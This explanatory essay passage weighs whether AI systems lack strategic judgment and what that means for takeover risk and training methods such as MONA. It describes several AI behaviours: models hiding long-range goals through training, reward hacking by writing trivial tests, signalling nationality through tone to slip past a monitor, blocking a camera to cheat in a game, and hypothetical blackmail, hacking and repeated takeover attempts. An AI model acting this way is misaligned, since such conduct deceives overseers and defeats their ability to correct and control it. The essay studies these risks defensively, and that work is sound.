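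Better learning methods also can't extract information that the outcomes don't contain. Any learner that has only wins and losses to go on needs about 780 elections to tell a plan that wins 55% of the time from one that wins 50%. A system could need fewer only if it started with relevant knowledge, from history books or other kinds of work. The specialists who predicted the spread of nuclear weapons seem to have had such knowledge. So Patel's forecast depends on how much of what a strategist needs to know is already in text, or in tasks that a computer can check, and mathematics is little help in estimating that.

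Researchers can test one implication of the forecast before 2030. If general improvements carry over, each new generation of models should get better at strategic tasks that its developers did not train it on. The simulated wholesaler offers slight support, since the only three models that earned more than a fixed buying rule were among the newest. To rule out direct training, researchers would need to keep a simulator private and test several generations of one company's models on it.

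## What would a lasting gap mean for AI takeover risk?

Such tests might show that each new generation of models improves greatly at engineering but barely at strategy. Barak and Edelman argue that such a gap would make it much harder for an AI system to take power from people. Other writers think an AI with poor strategic judgment could still take over, or do great harm by giving bad advice.

### People with AI engineers against an AI strategist

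Barak and Edelman imagine two competing firms. One has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, while AI runs the whole of the other. Both have excellent software, so the AI firm has an advantage only if its chief executive is the better strategist. They apply the same reasoning to a conflict between humanity and a hostile AI system with a long-range plan:

1. AI systems will greatly outperform people at short-range work, such as programming, but not at long-range strategy.
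2. People can use short-range systems that have no long-range goals of their own.
3. People will therefore have engineering skills as good as the hostile system's.
4. To win, the hostile system would need much better strategy than people have, and it will not have it.

The argument holds only while AI systems are not much better strategists than people. In the 1990s and 2000s, teams of a person and a chess program consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman note that there seem to have been no major tournaments for such teams since AlphaZero, presumably because the person would no longer add anything.

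Barak and Edelman expect short-range systems not to develop long-range goals, because training rewards each task separately. Suppose a developer trains a model to write programs that pass given tests, then lets it write the tests for its own future programs. The model could write one faulty test, accept a low score for it, and get high scores on every later program. They think it won't, because training never rewarded it for losing points on one task to gain more on another.

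A commenter on Barak and Edelman's essay replied that a model might acquire a long-range goal by accident and still do well in training. A model with almost any long-range goal would have a reason to score well, since low scores would lead training to change that goal. Its scores would look the same as those of a model whose only goal was to do the task. This argument is speculative. Barak and Edelman concede that training on short tasks could accidentally produce long-range goals, but they expect preventing this to be easier than giving the right goals to a system deliberately built to pursue long-range ones.

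People would also have to trust the systems on their side. Barak and Edelman suggest using short-range AI to monitor other systems and to help engineers write provably secure software. But monitors built from the same model may have the same faults. If each monitor misses one dangerous action in ten, three with unrelated faults would together miss only one in a thousand, while three identical copies would still miss one in ten. Monitors that shared the hostile system's goals might even help it.

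A takeover might not need superior strategy. Barak and Edelman themselves count hacking and technological research as engineering work, where they expect AI to excel. A system that could break into most of the world's computers might succeed with a crude plan, much as an army with far better weapons can win under mediocre generals. People would have AI programmers to fix security flaws, but an attacker could still get in through any computer where the fixes hadn't been installed.

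Repeated attempts could also make up for poor judgment. If each takeover attempt had a 2% chance of success, fifty independent attempts would have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. That chance would be lower if people responded to a failed attempt by improving their defences or shutting the systems down. An AI with weak strategic judgment is also more likely to try too early and reveal its intentions, so people would probably get more warning, which helps if they act on it.

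The online essay *Not all capabilities will be created equal* argues that AI agents will not threaten humanity's survival until they reach human level at strategic action in the real world, and that the danger is likely to follow soon afterwards. The necessary skills include persuasion, coalition building and planning over several years. Developers can already train persuasion on quick feedback, so an agent could have some of these skills long before the others.

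A commenter on that essay thought any early advantage would be limited because people would be using other AI tools. Its author agreed that such tools might in principle keep people ahead, but did not treat this as the main hope, because AI systems could use many of the same tools. By the essay's definition, strategic power also depends on resources, so an agent with no money and access to only one laptop does not have it, however good its judgment.

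### How deployment could close the gap

Reed expects AI systems to become good strategists only by working in the real economy. If he is right, a system that had improved itself in secret inside a data centre would be a poor strategist when it got out. AI companies' safety frameworks used to track whether a model could copy itself and survive on its own, but according to Reed, their main concern shifted in 2024 and 2025 to automated AI research. He concludes that this growing focus on research inside the companies may be misplaced.

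Reed would pay more attention to who holds records of real economic activity. He thinks companies and governments with such records have far more bargaining power than they realise, and mentions Ukraine as a government that already uses that power. He also suggests that AI companies might take over whole industries, one at a time, to get those records.

This conclusion depends on whether a takeover needs good strategy. A laboratory can train a model to break into computers without deploying it, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. The conclusion would also fail if better learning methods made models good at strategy without deployment. Reed's argument is therefore a good reason to watch deployment, but it does little to justify paying less attention to research inside the companies.

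An AI adviser could gradually collect the missing outcomes from the companies it advises. Suppose 3,000 companies are each deciding whether to open an office abroad or license their product to a local partner. When the two options look about equally good, the AI recommends one at random. After two years, the companies report whether the venture made a profit. If they all followed the advice, there would be about 1,500 results for each option, roughly enough to tell a 55% success rate from a 50% one. The companies would have to agree to share their results, and the answer would cover only one kind of decision.

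An adviser to governments would learn much more slowly than an adviser to companies. Even if all 193 United Nations member states faced the same choice and half took each option, the adviser could reliably detect only a very large difference in success rates, such as 70% against 50%. Governments also keep many of their most important decisions secret. AI systems may therefore become good at running companies well before they become good at running countries.

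AI advisers would gain influence while they learned, because every client that supplied an outcome would also be taking their advice. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) of RAND considers a future in which AI models guide most national strategy and compete mainly against other countries' models. He doubts that leaders will ever hand over their decisions completely, but he cites evidence of "cognitive surrender", in which people leave tiring and uncertain thinking to a model.

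Mazarr also had Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini react to one another's moves in strategic scenarios. The exercises suggested that AI strategists might trade dozens of moves a day, and that even models aware of the risk of escalation could drift towards conflict. Mazarr calls this evidence anecdotal because it comes from a few scenarios and models. That pace would give developers plenty of feedback on how rivals respond to each move, but no additional feedback on how conflicts end.

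Barak and Edelman think sensible company boards are unlikely to trust an AI chief executive blindly. But in Mazarr's scenario, leaders could lose control even without trusting AI blindly, because they could not keep up with the exchange and would be afraid to interrupt it. This could happen even if the AI systems were no better at strategy than the people they replaced.

### When a better strategist would be safer

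Weak strategic judgment could be dangerous even in an AI system that wants to help. In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai hopes that an AI system that is good at strategy would help people pause AI self-improvement. That hope depends on the system recognising how poorly it understands alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. A less competent system might carry on with self-improvement research because nobody had told it to stop.

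Other writers have proposed that AI systems should refuse to work on making AI more capable. Dai sees two problems with this. The systems may be too poor at strategy to see why they should refuse, and many human researchers don't refuse either. AI companies could also treat refusal as a fault and train it away. Dai would prefer a system that makes its case to people and helps them organise a worldwide pause.

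One commenter objected that many people already understand the danger but cannot get the world to coordinate. An AI adviser might help with coordination if it gave every government and company the same impartial advice, since each would know what the others had heard. The commenter also feared that developers might train models to underestimate the risks of more capable AI.

Dai warns that the plan could backfire if the systems are misaligned, because better strategic judgment would help them take over. Suppose better judgment raises the chance of a successful pause by 10 percentage points if the systems are aligned, and raises the chance of a takeover by 30 points if they are not. If a takeover would be as bad as a pause would be good, improving their judgment is worthwhile only if they are more than 75% likely to be aligned. If the two effects were swapped, the threshold would be 25%. Nobody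 can estimate these figures well. Dai offers the idea mainly to people who are already fairly confident that systems near human level will be aligned.

Developers may also produce the necessary skills in the wrong order. They can train persuasion using feedback from conversations that last a few minutes, but there is no comparable feedback for judgment about a worldwide pause. The resulting adviser might be very good at convincing leaders to adopt a plan and much worse at choosing one.

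### What long-range rewards might teach

A developer with enough data on long-term outcomes could train a model on them directly, but this might make the model more dangerous. Suppose a model advises a politician and training rewards it whenever its client reaches national office. Money, allies and control over party rules help in almost any campaign, so training would reinforce acquiring them. It would also reinforce blackmail that helped the client win and was never discovered. This would be an example of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward in a way its developer would not want.

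Another comment on Barak and Edelman's essay explains that punishing a model for a trick after discovering it can make the problem worse. Suppose a model makes a campaign look healthy by hiding supporters' complaints, and the developer finds out two years later. Penalising this in training may teach the model to report complaints, or it may teach the model to hide them for longer than two years.

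A model trained on outcomes may also learn plans that its overseers cannot follow. In 2016, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, made a move against the champion Lee Sedol that top players took for a blunder but that turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange move that leads to victory is a good move. But when a model suggests a strange political move, a campaign manager can't tell whether it is brilliant or a way to get a high score at the client's expense.

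### Rewarding only steps that an overseer approves

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a training method that avoids long-range rewards. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The two approaches value a step differently:

ordinary training: value of a step = reward now + expected later rewards

MONA: value of a step = reward now + overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later

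The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the consequences. Suppose an adviser suggests befriending the obscure official who will count the votes in six years, so that the official will falsify the result. Ordinary training would reinforce both the friendship and the fraud after the eventual victory, whereas MONA gives the friendship no extra reward unless the overseer already thinks it useful. As with any grade given in advance, the developer also doesn't have to wait eight years for the outcome.

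Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. In one task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program to pass them. It earned points for correct tests even if they covered only part of the problem. With ordinary training, it learned to write very simple tests that its programs could easily pass. Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on thorough tests it had not seen. Training with MONA produced better programs, though the measured reward was lower.

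In another task, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan using only the rewritten text. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and an identical English applicant's critically, which the monitor rarely detected. With MONA, nationality had little effect on the decisions, and the model did about as well as possible without using it.

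The researchers once reversed the monitor's penalty by accident, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still hid it. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before this training. A developer therefore cannot prevent hidden reasoning just by removing the penalty that seems to encourage it.

Both of these tasks had only two steps. A third task was a simple game in which a program pushes boxes into a hole. A camera ends the game when it detects the first box going in, but the program can block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports from the original data that a program with ordinary training cheated this way 91.5% of the time. A program trained with MONA never cheated and did the intended job 99.9% of the time.

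The overseer in that test had perfect foresight. Heath replaced it with one that learned from examples to predict whether a move would lead to the intended behaviour or to cheating. In the best run, the program still never cheated, but it did the intended job only 11.9% of the time. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the short training may explain much of the drop. The result leaves open whether an imperfect overseer can teach a difficult skill safely.

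Letting the overseer check the results of the model's own plans to improve the approval would bring back part of the incentive that MONA removes. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task by having a fixed model make a decision from each rewritten application and using its score as the approval. The model in training soon began to signal nationality again. An overseer could presumably still study how other people's plans turned out.

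MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that need only one step. A model can still gain by making a single proposal sound better than it is, so errors by human and AI graders remain a problem. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping each step small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. That is difficult in politics, where one public break with party leaders can decide a career.

MONA performs worse when the overseer does not recognise good plans. Farquhar and colleagues think that it could still produce superhuman systems, but that AlphaGo's famous move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn this way. In 2025 they thought the method was probably unnecessary for the systems of the time. They also describe a compromise in which a model learns from actual rewards over a few steps and from approval after that. In the box game, using actual rewards over more steps tended to improve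 performance but made cheating more likely.

In political strategy, developers may lose little by training on approval instead of outcomes, as long as outcomes remain scarce. Without thousands of eight-year results, they could not train a model to find a brilliant, incomprehensible campaign plan anyway. In business, AI advisers could eventually supply enough results to make training on outcomes possible. A developer that did so might get a better strategist than a competitor that relied on approval, and would have a strong commercial reason to accept the risk.
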